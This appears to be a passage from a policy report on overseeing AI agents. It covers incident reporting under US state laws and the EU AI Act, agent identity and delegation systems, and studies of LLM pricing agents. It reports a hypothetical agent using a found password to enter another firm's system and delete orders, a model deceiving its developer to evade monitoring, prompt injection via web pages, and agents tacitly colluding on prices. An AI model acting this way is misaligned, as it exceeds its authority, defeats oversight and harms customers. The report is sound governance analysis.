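- **Receiving incident reports**, so that somebody notices when forty deployers have the same fault.
- **Investigating accidents**, to find out why a serious failure happened.

American aviation divides this work among three agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and inspects airlines. NASA runs a confidential system for reporting errors and near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents.

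An agency that wrote a bad rule, or inspected an aircraft a month before it crashed, has a motive to blame the pilot. This is a good reason to give accident investigation to a separate agency. Reporting benefits from separation too, because pilots will tell NASA things they would hide from an agency that can suspend their licences. The FAA supports this arrangement by generally waiving penalties for accidental violations that a pilot reports to NASA within ten days.

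Separate agencies have to share information, though, and each needs its own specialists. A small country might reasonably put all four jobs in one agency and give the investigators their own head.

### Accident investigation without blame

Congress made the NTSB independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974. The Board can demand records and testimony, but it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It publishes what it considers the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to respond to any recommendation addressed to the department.

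Federal law keeps the Board's report out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can still hear the facts its investigators collected. Witnesses therefore risk less by being frank. Manufacturers and airlines lend the Board their engineers, who often understand the equipment best, but the Board excludes their lawyers and insurers from the investigation.

Separating investigation from blame also changes what investigators look for. If an agent uses a stolen password, a court will ask whether the deployer was careless. A safety investigator will ask why the agent could reach the password, why the harness accepted the command and why nobody saw an alarm. All three faults need fixing, whoever pays for the damage. This approach is especially useful for the multi-agent failures that Reid and colleagues describe, in which every step was reasonable and nobody was at fault, because a search for someone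 to blame would produce no recommendations.

The approach used in air accident investigation needs some adapting for AI agents. Airliners carry flight recorders because the law requires them, whereas an agent may leave only the logs that its deployer chose to keep. People investigating an agent would have one advantage, since they could run the same model on the same inputs a thousand times and see how often it repeats the mistake. They could do this only if the developer had kept the version involved, so a duty to preserve models and logs would have to come first.

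### Three state laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later. All three apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most of their duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis of a de facto national standard.

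A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, a term the laws define much as the FRONTIER Act does. It must follow the framework or face a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Because the developer writes its own framework, a company that makes vague promises is less likely to break them than one that makes exact promises. A New York bill would have the state set minimum standards for these frameworks, but it was still in committee in May, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026).

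None of the three laws gives officials a specific power to inspect a developer or halt a model. New York and Illinois come closest to licensing. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois has the same rule, run by its emergency management agency, but requires developers to renew the statement every year instead of every two. In both states, the statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the agency itself can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The New York office's power to add reporting requirements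 by regulation may matter more.

Illinois requires more checking. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the act entitles the state only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so a private firm may see more than the officials who enforce the law. Illinois protects whistleblowers much as California does, while New York's act has no section on them.

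### The EU AI Act after its amendment

The EU's AI Act covers far more companies, but many of its duties now start later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while the boot retailer's refund agent almost certainly would not.

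Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 will fall under the new duties only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not anyone modifies them. Agents change constantly, so how many of them the duties cover will depend largely on which updates regulators treat as substantial.

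Other duties already apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendment did not suspend the rules for general-purpose models, and that most transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. Companies that supply customer-facing agents must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, but when a shopper sends an agent in their place, there is no person in the conversation to inform.

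| Law | Model developer | Deployer | Interaction between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with yearly audits of large ones from 2028 | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Yes, mostly for high-risk uses from December 2027 | No specific duty |

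### One incident under the reporting rules

Suppose a delivery company in Chicago uses a coding agent that runs on a large developer's frontier model, which is also used in California and New York. On 1 March 2027 the company asks the agent to repair a scheduling fault. The agent finds a password in an old file, enters a medical supplier's system and deletes a list of orders. The company discovers this on 3 March and tells the developer at noon on 10 March.

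The three state laws require only frontier developers to report incidents, so the delivery company has no duty to report this one. The laws don't require it to tell the developer either, and the developer's deadline starts only when the developer finds out. If the delivery company had quietly restored the list, regulators might never have heard about the incident.

The developer's obligations depend on the harm. If the supplier loses $400,000 of stock and nobody is hurt, the developer has no duty to report it, because the loss is far below the $1 billion that would make it a catastrophe.

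Now suppose a patient is injured because a medicine doesn't arrive. The developer must report a "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, but the laws don't define loss of control. The developer could argue that the agent was under the delivery company's control, and that the company had left the password where the agent could find it. If the developer accepts that the incident qualifies, and had enough facts to reach that view on 10 March, it faces these deadlines:

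| State | Report goes to | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | 25 March |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Noon, 13 March |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Noon, 13 March |

If the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

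The laws also cover one kind of near miss. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside tests meant to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer also decides whether the risk has increased that much.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would fall below all three thresholds, as would most of the agent failures in the news in 2026. If a flaw made 10,000 agents each cause $200,000 of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but developers could argue that these were 10,000 separate incidents.

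European rules would treat the lost stock differently. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and sets no billion-dollar minimum, so a loss of $400,000 might qualify.

Other deployers would learn little from the American reports. All three states keep individual reports out of public records and publish only anonymous, combined information once a year. California's first annual report is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, so a company with the same password problem could wait a long time for a warning.

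### What government bodies can do now

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It can measure how good a model is at breaking into computers, but these agreements give it no power to search a company's records or block a release. The UK government also set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 without statutory powers, so the Institute has relied on developers for access. Cooperation has benefits, since a willing developer may explain things that an inspector wouldn't think to ask about, but developers may be least willing to cooperate when they have the most to hide.

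The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. It can request information and inspect companies remotely or on site. According to Orrick, the amendment makes it the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* adds that providers of high-risk systems in this group must report serious incidents directly to the Office. The Office would supervise an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, while national authorities would normally supervise one that a retailer builds on the same model. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

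In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created another voluntary test. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency are to develop a benchmark for models with advanced hacking abilities, and the NSA's director will decide which models qualify. Developers can choose to let the government assess those models before release. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the benchmark will be classified and that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

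The order depends on companies' cooperation, as does the White House accord that followed in September. Testing for hacking ability is relevant to agents because many of the year's incidents involved break-ins. But a test before release can't show what a model will do once a deployer gives it a company's passwords.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its power to compel evidence from AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify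 in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

These demands show that an American agency can already compel evidence without a new AI statute, though they are not findings that either company broke the law. The FTC's authority over unfair and deceptive practices also covers most businesses, including the boot retailer. That authority is less suited to harm that doesn't involve consumers, and the FTC usually acts after a practice has begun.

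### Too few experts, too slow?

Governments struggle to hire AI specialists, and even a large agency couldn't visit every deployer. If 100 inspectors each completed 20 inspections a year, they would need 500 years to visit a million companies. Inspectors would have to choose their targets, which is a good reason to collect incident reports first.

Relying on private auditors doesn't avoid the shortage of qualified people. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects Illinois's requirements to shrink the pool of qualified auditors considerably, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience. New York and Illinois will at least make large developers pay for the agencies that oversee them. An accident investigator could also be fairly small, since it would take only serious cases; the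 NTSB has about 400 staff.

Slowness is a stronger objection to detailed standards than to the other functions. The EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, and Orrick attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards. Accident investigations are also slow, and the NTSB often needs more than a year for a final report, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. But the NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and can issue urgent recommendations before the investigation ends. Incident reporting can be faster still, as the 72-hour deadlines show.

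### Who controls the inspector?

A public inspector might favour the government's friends or punish its critics. Hickok describes reports that, days after the June order, the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. She also objects that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, and that outsiders won't be able to obtain the criteria or the results through freedom of information requests. Hickok leads an advocacy organisation that wants stronger AI oversight, but her objection would apply to an administration of either party.

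She contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where governments publish their criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. An AI inspector could do the same and withhold only details that would help an attacker. Congress tried to protect the NTSB by giving its five members fixed terms and allowing no more than three from one party. This protection has limits, since President Trump removed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Having several agencies also helps, because if one state buried a report about a dangerous model, two others might still have a copy.

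### Most agents belong to deployers

The hardest objection to answer is that the American laws apply to the wrong companies. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that the act is aimed at developers of frontier models, not companies that deploy AI tools. Yet the delivery company chose the agent's permissions, left the password in reach and held the logs.

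Concentrating on developers makes some sense, because one correction to a model can protect thousands of deployers. Existing regulators can also reach deployers through laws that don't mention agents, such as consumer law for the FTC and data protection law for the UK's ICO. But each regulator sees only the part of an incident that falls within its remit.

Legislators could instead base a reporting duty on what happened rather than on who trained the model. For example, any business whose agent entered another organisation's system without permission might have to tell a public office within three days, using a short form. The AI Act takes a step in this direction by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities from December 2027. A broader duty would produce many trivial reports, so the office would need a quick way to sort them.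 Small firms would also need some assurance that an honest report wouldn't automatically lead to a fine.

Harm from interactions between agents would remain hard to trace. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent together cause a loss, each deployer may file a report describing only its own agent's part. The public office could match the two reports only if both identified the agents and the transaction in the same way, and no law yet requires that.

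## The case for shared identity, delegation and record systems

Without common identifiers, even a large inspectorate would struggle to match two companies' reports of the same failed purchase. Supporters of shared infrastructure think the lack of such identifiers causes many verification gaps. They want common ways to show whose agent is acting, what authority it holds and what it has done, so that the parties to a transaction can check one another.

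### Infrastructure outside the agent

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for these systems in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compare most AI safety research, which tries to improve the AI system itself, to training drivers. Roads also need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. They use "agent infrastructure" for the equivalent technical systems and shared protocols, which sit outside the agent and shape how it deals with others. Even the best training can't assure a counterparty that a human will be held responsible if a user tells the agent to commit fraud.

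The proposed infrastructure is meant to do three things. It would attribute actions to particular agents and people. It would also shape interactions, for example by giving agents a separate channel, which a website could close if malicious instructions began spreading between them. Finally, it would help people respond to harm by reporting incidents or undoing an agent's actions.

Attribution is most directly relevant to establishing who acted, with what authority, and what the agent did. Chan and colleagues divide it into three parts. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company that can be held legally accountable. Certification supports claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent identifier works like an aircraft's tail number and can include the identity binding and certifications.

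*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an earlier proposal that Chan also worked on, would give an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Two instances of one model can have different users and behave differently, so an identifier for the model would reveal little about either. But an identifier alone doesn't show what an agent is authorized to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) added a way for third parties to check that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific user, and that the user granted the permission it is using. This proposal would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one site through another or give an app access to their calendar.

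*AI Identity* cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran agents on shared keys. If five agents share a key, the log shows only that one of the five acted.

### From a verified company to a revoked credential

The proposed systems depend on digital signatures. A signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that they keep secret and a public one that they give out. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. If somebody changes $10,000 to $20,000 in the message, the check fails.

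Suppose a company sends an agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace. A complete system would work as follows:

1. An issuer confirms that the company exists and that the applicant may act for it. The issuer then signs a credential linking the company's name to its public key.
2. The company gives the agent its own pair of keys and signs an agent identifier, which confirms that whoever holds the agent's private key is the company's agent.
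3. The company signs a delegation. The agent may spend up to $20,000 on server hardware until Friday, and may let another agent arrange delivery.
4. The agent signs part of that authority over to a freight agent, which may spend up to $1,500 on delivery and nothing else.
5. Before agreeing to a deal, the seller's agent asks the buyer's agent to sign a fresh random number, which proves that it holds the private key and hasn't just copied a credential. The seller's agent then checks every signature back to an issuer it trusts, and confirms that nothing has expired and nobody passed on more authority than they had.
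6. Each side signs a record of the terms and its own actions.
7. The company revokes the delegation when the job ends or something goes wrong. The freight agent's authority ends with it.

Parts of this design appear in several proposals. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require the counterparty to check the whole delegation chain and reject any step that widened the authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token that names both the user and the agent. Many agents instead log in as the user, so the service can't tell whether the user or the agent acted. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), a paper by the vendor of one such system, includes a sample delegation. It caps the value of each transaction, allows 20 requests an hour during the day, expires after three months and gives an address for checking whether the issuer has revoked it.

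Chains of delegation are the least mature part of these systems. According to *AI Identity*, OAuth 2.0 handles a single delegation well but not a series of them.

Even a perfect chain wouldn't enforce a total budget. The procurement agent could agree to pay $15,000 to each of two sellers. Both would see valid authority for $20,000, neither would know about the other, and the company would owe $30,000. The company could divide the budget into separate delegations beforehand, or it could send every payment through a bank that keeps a running total.

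### What a signed record leaves open

Reid and colleagues point out that signing a record commits a participant to its accuracy but doesn't prove that the action happened. For example, a seller can sign a record that it dispatched forty servers on Tuesday without having sent any. The signature is still useful in a dispute, because the seller can't easily deny having made the claim.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the principal wanted the deal. A thief who stole the agent's key could produce one, and so could the agent if a malicious web page tricked it into buying the wrong thing.

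Signing also doesn't stop a company from replacing one of its own records with a newly signed version. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable. Each entry contains a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so if the company alters entry 4,000 of 10,000, the fingerprint in entry 4,001 no longer matches. But the company could recompute the remaining 6,000 entries almost instantly, so the log protects outsiders only if one of them holds a later fingerprint. If the seller received the fingerprint of entry 9,000 with its order, the company can't change any earlier entry without the seller being able to prove it.

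An event that the company never entered won't appear in the log, but it might appear in the seller's records. This is one reason Reid and colleagues want every participant to sign records of its own agents' actions, and want a shared identity system to link those records.

### Catching an unauthorised purchase

Reid and colleagues' procurement example shows which of these checks matters when an agent's authority changes. The buyer cut its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during the negotiation, but the agent had checked its authority only at the start. Suppose the agent then agreed to pay $16,000, which exceeds the new limit but not the old one.

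Most of the checks would pass. The buyer is a real company, the agent is genuine, and the company did sign a delegation for $20,000 that runs until Friday. Signed records would help establish afterwards what went wrong, but they wouldn't stop the deal. The seller would catch the problem only if the company had revoked the old delegation and the seller checked for revocation immediately before committing. If the company had only changed a number in its internal system, the seller wouldn't see the change.

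The buyer could also catch it alone. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for confirmation before closing the final deal, and this needs no shared infrastructure. But it relies on the buyer's software working properly, and here that software was at fault. A check by the seller would work even if the buyer's agent never asked for confirmation.

Short-lived delegations offer some protection without a revocation service, because an outdated limit expires with the delegation that contains it. If the company issued a new delegation each morning using the current limit, the agent would have the $10,000 limit by the day after the correction. However, an agent has to stop work whenever it can't obtain a new delegation, which is a nuisance in a negotiation that lasts for days.

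If all of this fails, a cooling-off period gives the buyer time to cancel, and the signed records give a dispute forum evidence. If the buyer revoked the delegation at 10 a.m. and the seller accepted the deal at 2 p.m. without checking, the seller should probably bear the loss, but the buyer should if the deal came before the revocation.

Courts may disagree. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible or whether the principal validly granted the authority. They propose an independent legal registry that would tie each agent to an identified legal person. Until a registry like this exists, marketplaces can write the rule about revocation into their terms.

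### Five jobs for institutions

Somebody has to run these systems, and the work falls into five jobs. The web already has institutions for all of them.

| Job | On the web | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer: verifies principals and signs credentials | Certificate authorities | Agent platforms, for their own agents |
| Registry operator: keeps track of identifiers | Domain name registries | Several small registries and no common one |
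| Standards body: sets formats and rules | Internet standards bodies and an industry forum | Competing drafts |
| Revocation service: announces cancelled credentials | Certificate authorities, helped by short expiry dates | Mostly short expiry dates |
| Dispute forum: decides who bears a loss | Courts and domain name arbitrators | Courts, marketplaces and card networks |

One organisation could do several of these jobs, but some combinations are unwise. For example, an issuer that also ran the dispute forum would have to rule on losses caused by its own mistakes.

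### Let's Encrypt and DigiNotar

When a browser opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which an issuer vouches that a particular public key belongs to that web address. The browser accepts the certificate only if the browser's maker trusts the issuer.

Reid and colleagues regard Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues website certificates, as the closest precedent for agents. It opened to the public in 2015 and made certificates free and automatic. A website can prove that it controls its address by posting a file that Let's Encrypt specifies, with no human involved. The encrypted share of page loads in Firefox rose from about 40% in 2015 to more than 80% in 2020. Reid and colleagues credit the free, automated service for this rise, but browser makers also began to label unencrypted pages as insecure, which gave site owners a strong reason to use the service. An issuer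 for agents would probably need similar pressure from the services that agents connect to.

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, shows what happens when a certificate issuer fails. In July 2011 intruders used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates. One for Google's sites let somebody intercept connections from around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but didn't tell the public or the browser makers. It became public in late August, after Google's Chrome browser warned an Iranian user about the certificate. Chrome gave the warning because DigiNotar wasn't on its built-in list of issuers allowed to vouch for Google's own sites.

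The main browser makers soon stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September. They have used the same power against much larger issuers. In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, which sold its certificate business that year. No regulator had to act, and the threat was credible because an issuer can't sell certificates that browsers reject. Chrome and Apple's Safari now also expect issuers to enter certificates in public tamper-evident logs, where a bank can look for certificates for its website that it never requested.

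### Where the likeness breaks

A web address has a single holder at any time, and software can check that someone controls it by having them post a file there. An issuer of agent credentials has to establish which person or company is behind an agent, which a posted file can't show. Identity checks cost money, so a free, automatic service would be harder to provide. Companies could partly solve this by vouching for agents under their own web addresses. OpenAI already publishes a key for checking ChatGPT Agent's web requests. But this key identifies the platform, and a retailer may need to know which shopper sent the agent.

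Web certificates also don't show that a site is honest, and fraudsters can get them for their own sites. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, is a cautionary example for people who want agent credentials to include claims about conduct. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that it often made no checks, and evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it didn't certify.

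Revocation has never worked well on the web. Browsers that couldn't reach an issuer often accepted the certificate anyway, so the industry has relied increasingly on short lifetimes. Since March 2026 a new certificate can last at most 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. Even 47 days is much too long for a spending limit that can change in an afternoon. Reid and colleagues see no reliable way to announce a revocation unless a central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check the credential. A counterparty that gets no answer must either take a risk or refuse and lose the sale, and Kroehl's system is designed to refuse.

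The most important difference in enforcement is that a handful of browser makers can cut off a bad certificate issuer for nearly everyone, whereas each seller may use different software to deal with agents. Card networks and large marketplaces come closest to having that power, but only over their own customers.

### Card payments are ahead of official standards

Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. Reid and colleagues report that holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards can authorise an agent to complete purchases. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time.

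Payments were a sensible place to begin because many of the necessary systems already existed. The bank has verified the cardholder, can enforce a total limit across many sellers, and can cancel a card within minutes. Cardholders can also dispute a charge through an established process. But these systems can't help with actions that involve no payment, such as the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. Recognising that an agent paid also doesn't show that it bought what the cardholder wanted.

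US government work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. The same month, the cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking industry how organisations might identify agents and which standards they would need. (The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).)

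The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, the description of a talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still referred to a "planned" project to demonstrate the technology. On the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE summarizes the comments but is still asking for views on the project's scope and feasibility.

NIST has made more progress on the components. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that software presents to a service. In October it published Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a short set of principles. But an official has acknowledged that federal agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports.

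The planned project also leaves out the hardest case. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project doesn't aim to manage external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. The project should therefore help a company control its own agents before it helps a retailer deal with agents from strangers.

### Which parts should government provide?

Alan Chan, lead author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, thinks governments can let companies build most of this infrastructure. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, he argues that developers will pay for spending limits and ways to identify agents, because customers prefer agents they can control and agents are more useful if websites will deal with them. He expects companies to do less about risks that spread across many companies, because few customers choose an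 agent for its effect on the wider economy.

He finds only one task that clearly requires government, which is to let others check official identity documents. For example, an agency could publish the public key for its digital IDs so that a supplier's software could confirm that the ID presented by a company's agent was genuine. This would cost little in countries that already have digital IDs.

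Otherwise, Chan wants governments to monitor whether private systems are secure, whether they treat all agents fairly and whether they work with one another. Consumer agencies could test new agents, and cybersecurity agencies could help organisations find weaknesses. If problems appeared, governments could bring companies together to agree standards, could regulate the companies, or could set up trusted institutions of their own.

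Reid and colleagues are less confident that an issuer will appear. They argue that no single party has both the standing and the funding to create a Let's Encrypt for agents, and suggest that a standards body might do it with government money. The record so far partly supports each side. Companies have built credentials for card payments, where they can earn fees. But no widely trusted issuer has emerged for agents that send messages, file forms or negotiate, so public money would do the most good there.

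### Agents that never register

People who run agents on their own computers have no obvious credential issuer, and nobody can make them find one. Reid and colleagues add that a commercial platform has no incentive to issue credentials to agents it doesn't control. Criminals also have strong reasons to avoid registering.

Shared identity can still help if services treat unidentified agents more cautiously. A retailer might let an anonymous agent browse and buy goods if it pays upfront, but refuse to send it $1,900 of equipment on credit. Honest users would then have a reason to register, and the retailer would lose less to dishonest ones. This works only if the retailer can tell which customers are agents. Chan expects websites to develop better defences against unwanted agents, but warns that capable agents may overcome them.

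Many users also share their passwords with their agents, so an agent looks to the service like an ordinary customer logging in, and no registry is involved. NIST's *Back to the Future* says this makes consumer agents harder to manage than those inside a company. It reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, is still in the early phases of work on credentials that tie an agent to its user. People will probably keep sharing passwords until delegating access is just as easy.

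### Privacy without anonymity for everyone

If a shopper's agent carried the same identifier everywhere, shops could combine their records of its visits. A retailer that learned the shopper had already tried six competitors might change its price. Chan and colleagues warn that identity binding could also discourage whistleblowers, expose people to harassment and help attackers choose which agents to target.

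Binding an agent to a person doesn't require publishing that person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only under set conditions, much as internet providers can identify customers in a criminal investigation. The agent could also use a different identifier at each shop. These measures would protect the shopper from retailers but not from the intermediary, whose records would be a tempting target for hackers and governments. Separate identifiers would also make it harder to detect one person posing as many.

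Asking for identity less often is a better protection. *IDs for AI Systems* says the case for identifiers is strongest where an agent could have a large impact, such as when it makes financial transactions or contacts real people. An agent that only compares prices could stay anonymous.

### Who decides which agents get in?

Large platforms could use identity checks to exclude competitors. A marketplace with its own shopping agent might reject a rival's credentials and call it a security measure. Chan accepts that companies may have reasons to favour certain agents or lock in their users, though he had seen no evidence of it yet. Browser makers could misuse the power they used against DigiNotar in the same way, since Google both makes Chrome and issues certificates.

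Kroehl points out that whoever runs a closed marketplace can apply its admission rules in secret. He proposes publishing enough evidence for outsiders to check, by redoing the calculations, whether a platform followed its own rules. This could expose favouritism in how it applies the rules, but it couldn't show that the rules themselves were fair. He also concedes that one organisation runs his system's registry. Open standards and several competing issuers would help, and competition authorities can already act against some kinds of exclusion.

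In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) object to the usual way of governing powerful algorithms, which is to build more algorithms, typically for identity, registration and licensing. They argue that each new layer leaves less room for human judgement. They want people to define and record agents' objectives and lead the audits, and the public to help design the rules.

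Some of this depends on the infrastructure the critics object to. Nobody can trace a delegated action to a responsible person without a record of who delegated it, and checking a signature is arithmetic that takes little judgement. Their objection is stronger against automatic exclusion. Suppose a revocation service wrongly lists a small supplier's agent at 3 a.m. on a Saturday. Every marketplace that consults the service may reject the agent within minutes, and the supplier could lose a weekend's sales. The service can apply the list by machine, but it should tell the supplier why the agent was listed and have someone on duty who can remove the listing.

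## Watching and stopping many agents at once

Identity checks and revocation help against an agent that is fake, unauthorised or already known to be dangerous, but not against genuine agents that each follow their instructions and together cause harm. Supporters of collective oversight want institutions that watch the whole group and can slow or stop it.

### Why checking each agent is not enough

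Reid and colleagues argue that individually safe agents do not necessarily form a safe system. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. An agent's behaviour depends on what the agents around it do.
2. A test of one agent covers only the surroundings that the tester thought to supply.
3. Some harms come from the combined effect of many actions, none of which does much harm alone.

The system could therefore fail even if every agent passed its own test. Individual tests are still useful because some limits on each agent also limit the group. For example, ten agents that can each spend at most $200 can't spend more than $2,000 in total. But no test of a single seller's agent can guarantee competitive prices, because one seller's high price does little harm while a rival charges less.

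Shared resources can fail in the same way. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language-model agents, given neutral instructions, harvested a shared fishery or pasture. The agents usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

### High prices without an agreement

Reid and colleagues illustrate the argument with several large businesses that sell the same goods in an online marketplace. Each uses an agent to set prices that maximise its own profit. The marketplace bans price fixing and the agents never message each other, but each can see the others' prices. Over many adjustments, each agent learns that rivals match its price cuts, which lowers everyone's profits, and often follow its increases. Prices settle well above the competitive level. The businesses have little reason to report this because they all profit from it.

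In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether this happens when sellers use different models. Four firms, each run by a cheap model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek, competed in a simulated market for 200 rounds. Lee instructed the agents to seek long-run profit and did not mention coordination. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times.

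High prices can last because rivals can punish a firm that cuts its price. Each unit cost 1.00 to make. With ordinary competition, the price would be 1.33 and each firm would earn 0.08 a round. If all four charged the monopoly price of 2.05, each would earn 0.20. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34. But if its rivals responded with competitive prices, it would gain 0.14 once and then lose 0.12 in every later round, leaving it worse off after two rounds of retaliation.

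When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Gemini firms captured 72% and DeepSeek firms 24%. GPT firms captured none of it because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which drives customers away.

Mixing the models didn't reliably lower prices. Based on the results from single-model markets, markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than expected, while those that included Claude were less collusive than expected. Claude and DeepSeek priced slightly below Gemini and earned more. The firm that raised the price therefore didn't gain the most, which makes it harder to decide whom to penalise.

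These were the cheapest models, set to minimal reasoning, and a formula simulated the customers. Results from other experiments are mixed on how robust the effect is. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10% when only one agent was patient and to 7% when one had less market data than the other. It was still 21% when the agents ran on models of different sizes. Differences in goals and information thus seem to protect customers better than differences in models.

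More sellers may help too. Keppo and colleagues found an increase of only 3% with five sellers. But *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), in which five GPT-4 firms chose how much to produce, found average prices 12–32% above the competitive benchmark. Some evidence also comes from real markets, though for older software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations which found that, in areas with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

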